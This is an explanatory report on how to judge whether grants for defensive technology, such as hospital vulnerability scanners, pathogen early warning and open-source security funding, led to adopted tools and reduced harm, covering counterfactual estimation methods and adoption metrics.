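# Evaluating whether defensive technology grants led to deployed tools and reduced risk

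## What does it mean for a defensive technology grant to have worked?

Defensive technology makes people harder to harm. Examples include software that finds security holes, air filters that slow the spread of a virus, rapid tests for a new disease, and browser tools that flag scams. Since 2023, foundations, governments and start-up investors have put money into such work, partly because they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make cyberattacks and engineered pandemics easier to carry out. Counting that money is much easier than finding out what it achieved. A grant can pay for a good tool that nobody installs, or for one that thousands of people install without reducing the number of successful attacks.

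### Defensive technology and d/acc

Several of these funders take their vocabulary from Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) divides technologies by whether they make it easier to attack people or to defend against attack. Attacking here broadly means acting against people's interests in ways they feel they must react to. Buterin proposed deliberately speeding up the defensive technologies, and called this policy d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential". "Differential" comes from differential technology development, an older idea in effective altruist writing that calls for promoting technologies that favour defence and discouraging those that favour offence.

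Buterin applied the idea to physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. In the last of these, people find it hard to agree on who the attacker is. A little over a year later, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) restated the idea as two conditions: technologies should shift the balance toward defence, and they should not give central authorities more power. A hospital security system controlled by one national agency might meet the first condition and fail the second, so an evaluator has to know which of them a funder cares about.

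The 2023 essay also concedes that some technologies can be used for both defense and attack. This matters when judging a grant, because a tool that finds flaws in hospital software is useful both to the hospital's staff and to a criminal trying to break in.

### Where the money comes from

Philanthropic grants are the most familiar form. In February 2025, the foundation Good Ventures awarded $3.43 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which sequences genetic material to spot new pathogens early (Good Ventures, *SecureBio*, 2025). In 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit tied to the AI company OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

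Governments often fund defensive technology through agreements other than grants. In May 2024, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched UPGRADE, a hospital cyber defence programme, with a plan to invest more than $50 million. The agency has made an initial commitment of up to $43 million to ten teams, according to its *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. These awards are "other transactions", which are neither grants nor procurement contracts, and the funding depends on each team meeting milestones. Georgia Tech (2025), which has one of the teams, reported an award of up to $12 million for a platform that helps hospitals find and fix flaws in their software, devices and networks. For DIGIHEALS, an earlier project on health-care security, ARPA-H announced up to $50 million across six contracts. All the award figures are ceilings,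 so calculating what a result cost requires finding out how much the agency actually paid.

A prize instead pays for a result after someone has shown it. For example, the AI Cyber Challenge is a competition to secure the open-source software in critical infrastructure. ARPA-H joined it as a partner of the defence research agency DARPA. In retroactive funding, donors also reward a project for what it has already done, but without a contest. Gitcoin, a funding platform that developed around Ethereum, recommends retroactive funding for d/acc because it rewards tools "that have already proven their defensive value".

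Accelerators invest in companies. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a small London cohort for founders of defensive technology companies at Entrepreneur First, a start-up programme. Entrepreneur First pays founders an initial sum for living or company costs, and takes no equity if they never form a company. It sets out the terms of its later investment separately for each location. Slidebean's *Entrepreneur First London*, a third-party listing, gives the London terms as £80,000 to £100,000 for 10% of the company. Those terms are for the London programme in general and may have differed for Clifford's cohort.

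### From money to less harm

Evaluators often describe a programme as a results chain, the sequence of steps by which money should turn into a benefit. For a defensive tool, the steps are money, output, adoption, protection in use and reduced harm. Output is whatever the grantee produced, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is continued use by the people the tool was meant to protect. Protection in use means the tool has changed something an attacker would encounter, for instance by fixing a vulnerability. Reduced harm means fewer or milder injuries, losses and outages than there would have been without the tool.

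Suppose a foundation gives four programmers $600,000 to write a free program that checks hospital software for flaws. The evidence that the money funded this work is ordinary bookkeeping, such as the grant agreement, payroll and invoices. Even at this step, the grant can fail. The team may not manage to hire, or the grant may replace money that another funder was about to give, in which case the foundation has paid for a program that would have existed anyway.

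After eighteen months the team releases its scanner. The public code proves that the program exists, but to learn whether it works, an evaluator would want an outsider to run it on machines with, say, 100 known flaws and count how many it finds and how many false alarms it raises. A scanner that passes this test in a laboratory may still fail on a hospital ward. ARPA-H considers the number and variety of connected devices, which differ from hospital to hospital, a major hurdle for security tools, and a scanner that four people tried on a dozen types of device will have to work on many more.

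Downloads are poor evidence of adoption, since trying a free program takes little effort. Better evidence would be that the same hospitals still run the scanner a year later and that somebody reads the results. Zaremba expects organisations with fewer resources to find it much harder to deploy defences as quickly as they need them. If that holds for hospitals, the ones that keep running the scanner may be the large ones with good security staff, which needed it least.

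Suppose the scanner reports a flaw in an infusion pump. The pump remains just as easy to attack until its maker writes a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, and the hospital takes the pump out of service, tests the patch and installs it. This is probably the weakest link in the chain in this example. According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, proactive vendors patch consumer products in days or weeks, while health-care technology can take over a year to patch at scale because hospitals have so many devices, limited IT resources and little tolerance for downtime. Devices that the maker no longer supports remain vulnerable far longer. An evaluator needs to know when the scanner reported each flaw, when the hospital fixed it, and on what share of its machines. Without repairs, the grant has only produced a longer list of known problems, which criminals can also find by running the free scanner.

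If the grant reduced harm, hospitals would have fewer successful attacks, shorter outages and fewer cancelled operations. But attackers may get in with a stolen password even where staff have closed every flaw the scanner reported. Or they may attack a nearby hospital that has no scanner, which moves the harm without reducing it. An evaluator therefore needs both incident records and an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant.

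In a hypothetical case, 200 hospitals install the scanner, and 80 still run it after a year. Those 80 find 1,000 serious flaws and fix 300 within the year. Scheduled updates from manufacturers would have fixed 200 of those 300 anyway, so only 100 were fixed because of the grant. The grant's additionality, the share of an outcome that would not have occurred without it, is therefore one third. The foundation's annual report could truthfully cite 200 hospitals and 1,000 flaws, but those figures would not show how many flaws were fixed because of the grant.

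As for harm, if one hospital in fifty suffers a serious attack in a typical year, the 80 hospitals can expect 1.6 attacks a year in total. A scanner that cut the risk by a quarter would reduce that to 1.2. Nobody could detect that difference in a single year's records, because if attacks are independent, about one year in five would have no attacks on these hospitals even if the scanner did nothing.

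### Delivery, use and effect

People who call a grant a success may mean that the grantee delivered what it promised, that the intended users adopted it, or that the grant reduced harm. Writers easily shift between these meanings. Buterin, looking back on the first year of d/acc, wrote that the work was "bearing fruit" and listed, among other things, progress in open-source vaccines, growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air, and a privacy-protecting form of cryptography in government identity systems. Progress on a vaccine is output, recognition of the value of indoor air is a change of opinion, and government use of cryptography is adoption. The list includes no measured fall in infections or attacks. That is unsurprising in a survey of such a young field, but a reader could easily conclude that people are already safer.

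Funders also set their goals at different points along the chain. Good Ventures funded SecureBio to do more sequencing and to research early-warning systems, which it can do without ever detecting an outbreak. Alicia Jackson, the director of ARPA-H, wants hospitals to secure vulnerable equipment "in days instead of months" and to keep caring for patients even under attack. Time to repair measures protection in use, and an evaluator could track it from the first week. Whether care continues under attack is a question about harm, which an evaluator can answer only with a simulation or after a real attack.

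The phrase "because of the grant" is harder to apply when several funders back the same work. SecureBio later also took money from the OpenAI Foundation for early warning, restricted to its detection team. If that team one day catches an outbreak in time, both foundations could say that their money made it possible, and both might be right, but adding their claims together would count the same outbreak twice.

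A tool can also reduce risk without preventing any harm, because risk includes how likely harm was and how bad it could have been, as well as what happened. An early-warning system that runs for ten years without encountering an engineered virus has prevented no harm, but it may have lowered the risk throughout. A grant whose tool nobody adopted may still have been a sensible decision given what the funder knew at the time. Evaluators who score only outcomes will push funders toward projects that are unlikely to fail and have visible users.

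### Tools without a price

A company that sells a security scanner can see from its accounts each month whether customers value the product enough to keep paying for it, given its price and its rivals. Renewals are weak evidence of protection, because customers mostly cannot see the attacks that a product stopped.

The free hospital scanner leaves no such record. It is a defensive public good, a protective tool or service that benefits many people who do not pay for it. Patients benefit without knowing that it exists. Hospitals that never install it also benefit if one hospital reports a flaw in a pump and the manufacturer patches it for everyone. Buterin describes public goods as projects that are valuable to very large groups of people but lack a natural business model. Gitcoin's examples include OpenSSL and Tor, security tools that millions of people depend on but that have historically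 been underfunded relative to their importance. Because such tools lack revenue, they are hard to fund and hard to evaluate.

Funders have tried to replace the missing price with votes and expert panels. Buterin, who helped design some of these schemes, takes seriously the criticism that they lack rigour, reward whatever sounds good and favour insiders. Under quadratic funding, a project's share of a common pool depends more on how many people donate to it than on how much they give. Buterin writes that in practice this can become a popularity contest in which visible applications get money and the background software they rely on gets none. Smaller expert panels reduce this problem but give more weight to personal ties. Asking people what something is worth does not solve the problem either. In a well-known study that Buterin cites, people offered roughly $80 to save birds, whether there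 were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

In deep funding, Buterin's own remedy, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to an outcome and by how much. Competing AI models then fill in the comparisons the jurors had no time to make. This may well produce more consistent judgements, but they are still opinions about value. A juror who has never seen a hospital's repair logs cannot know whether anyone fixed the pumps.

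### Who wants an evaluation

Programme staff at a foundation or agency have to decide whether to renew, enlarge or end a grant. Good Ventures faced that choice with SecureBio, since the 2025 award followed earlier support in August 2023. How much evidence staff need depends on the decision. An agency needs proof that the team has done the agreed work before it releases a milestone payment, and a study of attack rates would arrive years too late to help. It needs far more evidence than proof of delivery to decide whether hospital cyber defence deserves another $50 million.

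Donors want to know where additional money would change most, but they rarely see inside the organisations they choose among. Owocki (2026) argued in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, on Gitcoin's site, that d/acc needs mapping and vetting as well as capital, so that money can go to "what actually reduces harm". Public auditors have the narrower job of checking whether an agency spent taxpayers' money properly, got what it paid for, and set targets that anyone could test.

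Outside analysts compare kinds of funding, for instance whether prizes yield more tools in use per dollar than grants do. The sums at stake are growing. Zaremba said the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend more than $1 billion over the following year across several programmes, and $25 billion in the longer run on AI resilience and the life sciences together. Analysts have less reason than funders or grantees to hope for a good result, but they also have the least access to evidence, because hospitals and vendors usually hold the scan logs, repair dates and incident reports and have their own reasons to keep them private.

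## How can an evaluator estimate what would have happened without the grant?

In the hospital scanner example, the grant's additionality of one third was easy to calculate because the number of flaws that manufacturers would have fixed anyway was made up. In practice, an evaluator can't observe the same hospitals without the grant, so they have to estimate what would have happened, either by reasoning about what other people would have done or by looking at similar projects that did not get the money.

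### Another funder, a delay or a rival

Without the grant, another funder might have paid for the same tool. The team might also have built it later, in spare time or after a second round of applications. Or the tool might never have been built, and hospitals would have installed a rival product that did much the same job. These possibilities can overlap, and the evaluator needs a different correction for each.

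If another funder would have paid for a project, the grant frees that funder's money for something else. The charity evaluator GiveWell gives the example of granting $10 million to a vaccine programme that a government would otherwise have funded. The same people get the vaccines either way, but the government can now spend $10 million on a lower-priority programme, which is what GiveWell's money really bought. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) applies the same logic to a charity that spends $5,000 and draws in another $5,000 from a government for a scheme that saves 1,000 lives. The government's $5,000 would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so the charity can claim credit for 750.

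What other funders would have done matters for defensive technology because a few funders often back the same teams. If Good Ventures had turned SecureBio down, the OpenAI Foundation might or might not have given it more money. GiveWell has much more practice at judging how other funders would act, but still treats these judgements as a major uncertainty in its analyses of the charities it recommends most. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) recommends a grant for research into why other funders pass over the projects that GiveWell supports.

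A delay is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a grant pays for a tool that protects 2,000 hospitals for ten years, or 20,000 hospital-years. Without the grant, there is a 60% chance that the tool arrives two years late and a 40% chance that it never arrives. If it would have come late, the grant bought only the first two years, which is 4,000 hospital-years. If it would never have come, the grant bought all 20,000. The expected effect is

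2,000 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10) = 10,400 hospital-years.

So the grant's additionality is 52%. If the grant cost $2 million, each hospital-year of protection cost about $192, not $100.

The answer depends heavily on the 40% chance that the tool would never have arrived without the grant. Each additional ten percentage points adds 1,600 hospital-years, so an estimate of 10% would give 5,600 and one of 70% would give 15,200. The calculation also assumes that protection ends on the same date in every case, for instance because hospitals replace the devices that the tool was written for. If a late tool would also have run for ten years, the grant moved some protection earlier and added much less in total.

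Suppose a commercial product would protect half of the hospitals from the third year on if the tool never arrived. Without the grant, the hospitals would then lose 12,000 hospital-years of protection instead of 20,000, and the expected effect of the grant would fall to 7,200. A free tool can also discourage a company from building a better one. An evaluator who looks only at the funded team will miss both effects.

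The probabilities in such a sum are usually guesses. Evaluators often ask grantees what they would have done without the money, but a team that hopes for a second grant has a good reason to say it would have given up. The outcomes of similar applicants who got no grant are more convincing evidence.

### Drawing lots among applicants

A lottery gives the cleanest comparison. If chance alone decides who gets the money, winners and losers should on average be alike in everything else, including ambition, skill and access to other funders. Any later difference too large to be due to chance is then an effect of winning.

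The Dutch government ran such a lottery in 2004. It offered small and medium-sized firms vouchers worth €7,500 to spend on research at universities and other public institutes, and 1,044 firms applied for 100 vouchers. *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006) compares 71 winners with 242 losers, using telephone interviews. During the three months in which winners had to place their orders, 87% of winners and 8% of losers commissioned research, a difference of 79 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 71 to 87). Of every ten vouchers, about eight paid for a project that would not otherwise have gone ahead in that period, one paid for a project that would have happened anyway, and one went unused.

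"In that period" matters because a voucher with a deadline encourages firms to bring forward work they had already planned. Cornet and colleagues found some evidence that a few firms did this, but too few firms had commissioned research at other times for them to measure the effect. In the following four months, 19 of the 242 losers commissioned research, compared with 3 of the 71 winners, which narrowed the gap slightly but left most of it.

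The lottery did not show that the research was worth having. Of the 61 winners' projects with a known value, 44 cost exactly €7,500, so most of those firms apparently put in no money of their own. Evidence about benefits came much later. *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers* (Roelandt and van der Wiel, 2020) used official statistics to follow the firms for twelve years. It reported that winners had a 4% higher survival rate than losers, spent 12% more hours on research and development, and employed 12% more people. It found no significant direct effect on productivity. Roelandt and van der Wiel both worked for the Dutch economics ministry, which had run the scheme, but random allocation and official records gave them less room to favour it than a survey of winners would have.

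In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta used a lottery to test Creative Credits, which small firms could spend on services from creative businesses. According to the evidence centre What Works Growth, 150 of 672 eligible firms won credits at random and 301 others served as controls. The winners innovated more at first and their sales grew faster, but here, by contrast, neither difference was still significant a year after the projects ended. So an evaluator cannot tell from an early gain whether it will last.

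Few funders of defensive technology could copy these schemes directly. A foundation choosing among eight very different biosecurity proposals has too few applicants for random selection to even out the differences between them, and its staff may reasonably refuse to leave a good proposal to chance. As a compromise, a funder could let reviewers pick the clear winners, then draw lots among the proposals they cannot rank. The American think tank IFP says Britain's Metascience Unit has produced evidence on partly random awards of this kind.

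A funder could also choose users by lottery. If 400 hospitals want help installing the scanner and the budget covers 200, a lottery is fair, and the other 200 can get help a year later. Comparing the two groups during that year would show what the scanner does for a hospital that has it. To judge whether the scanner would have existed without the grant, the evaluator would still need an estimate like the 60% and 40% above.

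### Applicants just above and below the line

The economist Sabrina Howell notes in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that most agencies dislike experiments. But many score their applicants and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. The last applicant to win and the first to lose may differ by only a point or two, and their order could easily have been reversed. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff is therefore close to comparing the winners and losers of a lottery. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

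Howell used it on the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which US federal agencies fund research at small firms. Her main study covers the Department of Energy, where a firm first competes for a Phase 1 award of up to $150,000 to test an idea. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 award of up to $1 million. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, and a separate office sets the cutoff. An average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners (Howell 2019, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*), so she had to pool many competitions to get enough firms near the cutoff.

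*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early draft of the study, found that a Phase 1 award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19% and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), also concluded that the award roughly doubles the chance of venture capital. These effects are large for a small award, but a plain count of successful winners would still overstate the award's effect. Of every 63 winners that earned revenue, about 52 would have done so without the award. The additionality, meaning the share of successes caused by the award, is therefore about 17% for revenue and about 47% for venture capital.

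Howell's 2019 report adds figures from patent and census records. A Phase 1 award increased a firm's patents, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250%. It also increased employment by about 19% and revenue by about 15%. The much larger Phase 2 award doubled citation-weighted patents but had no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. There were too few Phase 2 applicants per competition to use the cut-off method, so these estimates come from a simpler comparison of winners with losers, which probably overstates the award's effect. Howell had no data on whether anyone deployed the technology, which may be the most important point in the report for someone funding defensive tools.

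*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) measures an outcome closer to deployment, which is whether firms that applied to US Air Force competitions later won military contracts. It followed 2,283 firms that had never won a small-business award before. Some applied to conventional competitions, in which the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. Others applied to open competitions and proposed whatever they thought the Air Force might need. Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme by 11.4 percentage points, or 69% of the average rate. If the award had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance only about 2% of the time (p = 0.019), though the interval around the estimate is wide. Winning a conventional award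 had no positive effect, even though conventional awards were worth about $150,000 each, compared with about $50,000 for open awards.

Howell and colleagues treat the later contract as adoption, because the military has no other way to use what the programme produces. But they match awards to contracts by firm, not by technology, so if a firm won an award for a drone sensor and later sold the Air Force some software, the sale would count as adoption. A contract is also weak evidence that anyone in the field uses the product.

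The design works only if nobody can adjust scores to move a preferred applicant across the funding cutoff. In the Air Force programme, three evaluators scored each application separately, and 81% of applicants had at least one score that would have fitted better on the other side of the cutoff. The scores must also exist before the decision and determine who wins, and the analysis must allow for the possibility that higher-ranked firms would do better even without a grant. Many foundations would fail to meet the requirement for prior scores, because their staff discuss a proposal until they agree and may never score it.

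A cut-off comparison also estimates the grant's effect only for applicants near the line. This is useful to a funder deciding whether to enlarge a programme, because the extra money would go to these applicants. It is less useful for judging the top-ranked project, which other funders are also most likely to want. In both of Howell's settings, however, firms ranked far above the line did not do much better than those just above it, so the results may apply more widely there.

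Losing can also change what applicants do, which makes losers an imperfect stand-in for a world without the grant. *Study*, a news article by Williams in *The Scientist*, describes an analysis of an early-career research award. Applicants who just missed the award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who just got it, partly because they applied for less. If rejection discourages people, the gap between winners and losers overstates the money's effect. Cornet and colleagues worried about the opposite, that firms which lost the lottery might commission research anyway because applying had given them the idea.

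The choice of outcome matters too. Further funding, which grant reports often present as an achievement, can come without any visible increase in output. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a 2026 British study, found that winners of a medical award later received far more research income than unsuccessful applicants, but did not publish more or receive more citations.

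Lotteries and cut-offs account for other funders and delays, since the losers can still find money elsewhere or finish late. Neither method handles rivals well. If the winner and the runner-up were building similar scanners and only the winner finished, an evaluator using either method would credit the grant with an extra scanner, even though hospitals would have had one without the grant. Howell looked for harm to losing firms in the energy programme and found no sign of it, but it would be unwise to assume the same in a narrow field with two or three serious teams.

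### Comparing changes over time

Often an evaluator has no lottery or ranked list to use, only a funded project and many unfunded ones that never applied. Comparing them directly is misleading because funders pick projects for being unusual. Difference-in-differences avoids part of this problem by comparing changes rather than levels. Suppose a funded software library fixed 40 bugs a quarter before its grant and 70 after it, while an unfunded library went from 50 to 60. The funded library improved by 30 and the other by 10, so the estimated effect of the grant is 20 more bugs fixed a quarter.

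This holds only if the two libraries would have changed by the same amount without the grant, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test this assumption directly, and it fails when a funder picks projects that were already growing quickly, or that had just had a crisis and would have recovered anyway.

A synthetic control compares the funded case with a weighted average of several unfunded cases, with weights chosen so that the average matches the funded case's record before the grant. Suppose no single library resembles the funded one, but an average weighted 60% to a fast-growing library and 40% to a slow-growing one followed its record closely for five years before the grant. After the grant, the fast-growing library fixes 80 bugs a quarter and the slow-growing one fixes 40, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64. The funded library fixes 70, so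 the estimated effect is 70 − 64 = 6 bugs a quarter. Most of the 20 in the earlier estimate was growth that had started before the grant.

The estimate is more believable the longer and more closely the synthetic control matched the funded project before the grant. But the method can't separate the grant's effect from that of another event that affected only the funded project at about the same time as the grant, such as a company hiring one of its developers to work on it full-time.

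### Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund

The Sovereign Tech Fund is a good test of these methods because it pays for defensive public goods and much of its grantees' work is on public record. The German economics ministry launched it in 2022 to support free software that other software depends on. Contracts start at €50,000, have no upper limit and run for 6 to 24 months. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, July 2026) used a version of synthetic control to estimate what the money had changed.

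The study covers four of the 187 projects the fund has supported, all from its pilot round, because these had the longest record after funding. They are the Python Package Index and RubyGems, from which programmers download ready-made code; Fortran, a language for scientific computing; and curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. The contracts varied considerably, with curl's covering 122 known bugs and the Python Package Index's mainly new features. The four projects keep their code and its history in 12 online repositories.

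Domenech Burin drew controls from a public list of the million most critical open-source projects. He used statistical matching to select 62 unfunded repositories that resembled the funded ones in how much other software depended on them, how many people had bookmarked or copied them, how their packages ranked, and whether a company owned them. Matching removed about three quarters of the average difference between the groups, but visible gaps remained on three of the six measures.

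An ordinary synthetic control handles one funded case at a time, so the study uses a generalised version. It models each repository's quarterly activity as a sum, λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …, plus noise. Each f is a pattern over time that many projects share, and each λ is how strongly a repository follows it. The method first estimates the patterns from the unfunded repositories. It then uses each funded repository's history before its contract to estimate how strongly it followed them, and projects its later activity as if it had not been funded. The estimated effect is the average gap between actual activity and this projection.

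Domenech Burin measured seven outcomes. A commit is one recorded change to the code, and a change request is a proposed change that somebody else reviews before merging. An issue is a bug report or a request, and a release is a new published version.

| Outcome | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Merged change requests | +176% | 0.040 |
| New change requests | +138% | 0.038 |
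| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

The study gives percentages only for the four significant results. The other three here were calculated from its estimates with the same formula. Domenech Burin concludes that the money led existing developers to do more, but didn't attract new ones or clear the backlog faster. The finding on contributors fits this conclusion well. The finding on closed issues is less clear, because the estimate is +127% and the data are too noisy to tell whether that is a real effect or due to chance.

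The significant results are limited evidence because the 12 repositories belong to only four projects, and five of the 12 belong to the Python index. Repositories that share developers and a contract tend to improve or decline together, so the study has closer to four independent cases than twelve. The confidence intervals are also wide, and Domenech Burin advises reading the results as a sign of the effect's direction, not as precise estimates of its size. It would be a mistake to quote the 144% as the return on a typical grant from the fund.

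Testing seven outcomes gives seven chances of a fluke. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.007. The results for commits and new issues remain significant at that threshold, but those for new and merged change requests do not. The correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as these probably are, but it is still a reason to treat the change-request results as tentative.

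The paper also leaves some issues unresolved. It reports 54 quarters of data before funding, starting in 2015, although only 46 quarters passed between the start of 2015 and the middle of 2026. It concludes that all the effects point in the same direction, but this doesn't account for releases. The percentages come from logarithms of data that include many quarters with no activity. Zero has no logarithm, so those quarters need an adjustment, and the percentages can depend a lot on which adjustment the analyst chooses.

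Domenech Burin is a data scientist at the Sovereign Tech Agency, which now runs the fund. An employee knows the contracts better than an outsider would, but may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the agency. The study does report the disappointing outcomes as well as the good ones, and its code is public, so others can rerun the analysis.

Even if every number were exact, these would only measure activity. A contract that pays developers to change code should produce more commits, so a rise in commits mostly confirms that they did the work. It is also some evidence that the grant didn't just displace volunteers or company staff, since commits would then have barely risen. But a commit can fix a vulnerability, add a feature or introduce a new flaw. More issues may mean that more people are paying attention, that the new code has more bugs, or that somebody is flooding the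 project with AI-generated reports. Domenech Burin acknowledges these ambiguities.

The estimate that funded projects released less often deserves more attention than the paper gives it. People who install software generally receive a fix only when the developers publish a new version, so if the estimate is right, some of the extra work may have reached users late. The estimate may also be an artefact, because the method matched the projects' earlier release records poorly. Either way, none of the seven outcomes tracks a vulnerability from report to fix to installation.

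The controls are probably the biggest weakness. The 62 control repositories resemble the funded ones in popularity and importance, but the matching doesn't show whether their developers wanted money, had time to use it or had a plan ready. A team that applies for a grant is often about to do more work on its project even without the money. The matching also leaves out how vulnerable each project was and where it was in its life cycle, both of which the fund may well have considered.

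Domenech Burin says a better comparison group would be the projects that the agency shortlisted but lacked the money to fund. Their developers had also applied, and the agency had also judged their software important and their plans sound. The main remaining difference would be the money, much as it is for Howell's firms on either side of the funding cutoff. The study could not use these projects because their developers had not consented to the use of their data for research.

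Howell faced a similar obstacle because the names of losing applicants in the energy programme are confidential. She got access by becoming an unpaid employee of the department, but an outside analyst studying a private foundation does not have that option. The funder could easily remove the obstacle by asking every applicant, on the application form and before winners are chosen, to let researchers follow the project whether or not it gets the grant.

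## How is the adoption of a defensive tool measured?

The study of Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund could count changes to code because developers leave a public record of them. People who use a tool rarely leave such a record, so evaluators usually have to measure use indirectly. The indirect measures that are easiest to collect tend to be the least informative.

### From release to correct use

The weakest evidence of adoption is a release, which shows only that other people could use the tool. A team can also raise its release count by publishing every small correction as a new version.

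A tool's download count is the number of times its file was fetched, more often by a machine than by a person. Many companies test their software automatically whenever a programmer changes it, and each test may download every component again. A company that runs 300 tests a day could add about 110,000 downloads a year without adding any users. The count can also be too low, since a hospital's IT department may download the tool once and copy it to 500 computers. Developers can also inflate the count with a short script that downloads their own tool repeatedly.

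When a tool is meant for other programmers to build into their software, an evaluator can count dependent packages, which are published programs that list the tool as a component. This is better evidence of adoption than downloads because a developer had to decide to rely on the tool. But many public packages are abandoned experiments, and the count omits the private software that runs in hospitals and banks. A program can also include an encryption library and never turn the encryption on. A team could inflate the count by publishing dozens of trivial packages that depend on its tool.

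A tool reaches far more people when an operating system, browser or web host includes it by default, because most users would never have looked for it. This complicates evaluation because one agreement with a large host can add millions of accounts to the adoption count overnight, including dormant accounts and those with the feature switched off.

Active installations are copies that have recently done something observable, such as contacting a server for updates in the past 30 days. This count leaves out abandoned copies, but it also misses machines behind a hospital firewall and may count a computer twice if staff reinstall the program. A longer window inflates the count. If "active" means any contact in the past year, the total includes people who stopped using the tool eleven months ago.

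The strongest measure of adoption is continued correct use, with a current version and the right settings. Evaluators can usually establish this only by inspecting or testing systems, which is too expensive to do for more than a sample. If the grantee chooses the sample, for example by picking which hospitals are inspected, the result will overstate adoption.

### The stages of a security fix

Counts of fixed vulnerabilities are just as easy to misread. Somebody reports a flaw, the developers confirm it, they write a patch, they release a version that contains the patch, and users install that version. Here are invented figures for one tool over one year:

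| Stage | Count | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,000 | Reports, including duplicates and mistakes |
| Confirmed | 400 | Separate flaws that the developers could reproduce |
| Patched | 250 | Flaws corrected in the developers' own copy of the code |
| Released | 200 | Flaws corrected in a published version |
| Installed | 90 | Flaws corrected on at least half of the affected systems |

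A grantee who cites 1,000 vulnerabilities and another who cites 90 may have achieved the same thing but counted at different stages. The count at the "installed" stage also depends on a threshold, because installation is measured across systems, while the other stages count reports or flaws. If the evaluator required 90% of systems to have the fix instead of half, the count might fall from 90 to 20.

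Dividing the patches written in a year by the flaws reported that year can give more than 100%, because many of the patches fix flaws reported the year before. A sounder method is to take all the flaws reported in one quarter and record how many have reached each stage six and twelve months later. This would also show which stages delay fixes. In the Sovereign Tech Fund study, for instance, funded projects changed more code but seemed to publish fewer releases. Once a release is published, how quickly users install it varies widely.

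### How much protection a tool gives

An evaluator can combine reach, correct use and effectiveness in a simple formula:

protection in use = share of exposed systems reached × share of those using the tool correctly × efficacy when used.

Efficacy is the share of risk that the tool removes when people use it properly. Suppose hospitals have 50,000 infusion pumps that an attacker could reach over a network, and the scanner covers 20,000 of them, or 40%. Staff keep the scanner up to date and install the patches it flags for 60% of the covered pumps, which halves the risk of a successful attack on those pumps. Protection in use is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. The scanner removes 12% of the total risk, although the grantee could truthfully report that it covers 40% of pumps.

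The formula can help funders decide what to fund next. Doubling the scanner's reach to 80% would double protection to 24% if nothing else changed. But hospitals that join late may have fewer security staff, and if correct use fell to 35% overall, protection would reach only 14%. Training staff at the hospitals already using the scanner, to raise correct use from 60% to 90%, would give 18%.

Errors in these estimates also multiply. If the evaluator knows only that reach is between 30% and 50%, correct use between 40% and 80%, and efficacy between 30% and 70%, protection could be from under 4% to 28%. Efficacy is probably the hardest to estimate, because laboratory tests don't include attackers who change their methods.

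The calculation assumes that every pump is equally at risk. If criminals prefer small hospitals and the scanner has mostly reached large ones, 12% is too high. The calculation also ignores adoption that would have happened without the grant. If one third of adoption was due to the grant, as in the earlier hospital example, the grant would account for only 4 of the 12 percentage points.

### Matching the measure to the grant

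*A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that the figures a funder should collect depend on what the money was for. Two of its four authors belong to a consortium that evaluates the European Commission's Next Generation Internet programme, and a third evaluates funding at the Sovereign Tech Agency. They know the practical problems well, but their own funders have an interest in the findings.

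If a grant pays for bug fixes, the evaluator should look at bugs. If it pays for community building, the mix of contributors or the project's governance may matter more. Osborne and colleagues advise against collecting every metric and seeing which ones changed. They are also wary of judging a project only by its agreed milestones, since this may measure compliance rather than impact.

They separate direct from indirect effects, and effects inside the project from effects on the people and software that depend on it. For the hospital scanner, faster replies to bug reports would be a direct effect inside the project, and security updates reaching hospitals would be a direct effect outside it. An industry standard that grew out of the scanner would be an indirect effect. Some effects appear within a year, while others take more than three and are much harder to trace to the grant by then.

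Funding can also harm a project by discouraging volunteers, rushing developers into adding features with new vulnerabilities, or making the project dependent on one funder. Osborne and colleagues cite an evaluation of Germany's Prototype Fund, which had given €12.3 million to 293 software projects. About two thirds finished a working prototype and roughly 60% continued development after the money ended, but over half struggled to find further funding. This is a danger with defensive tools because users who rely on one that nobody maintains may be worse off than if they had never adopted it.

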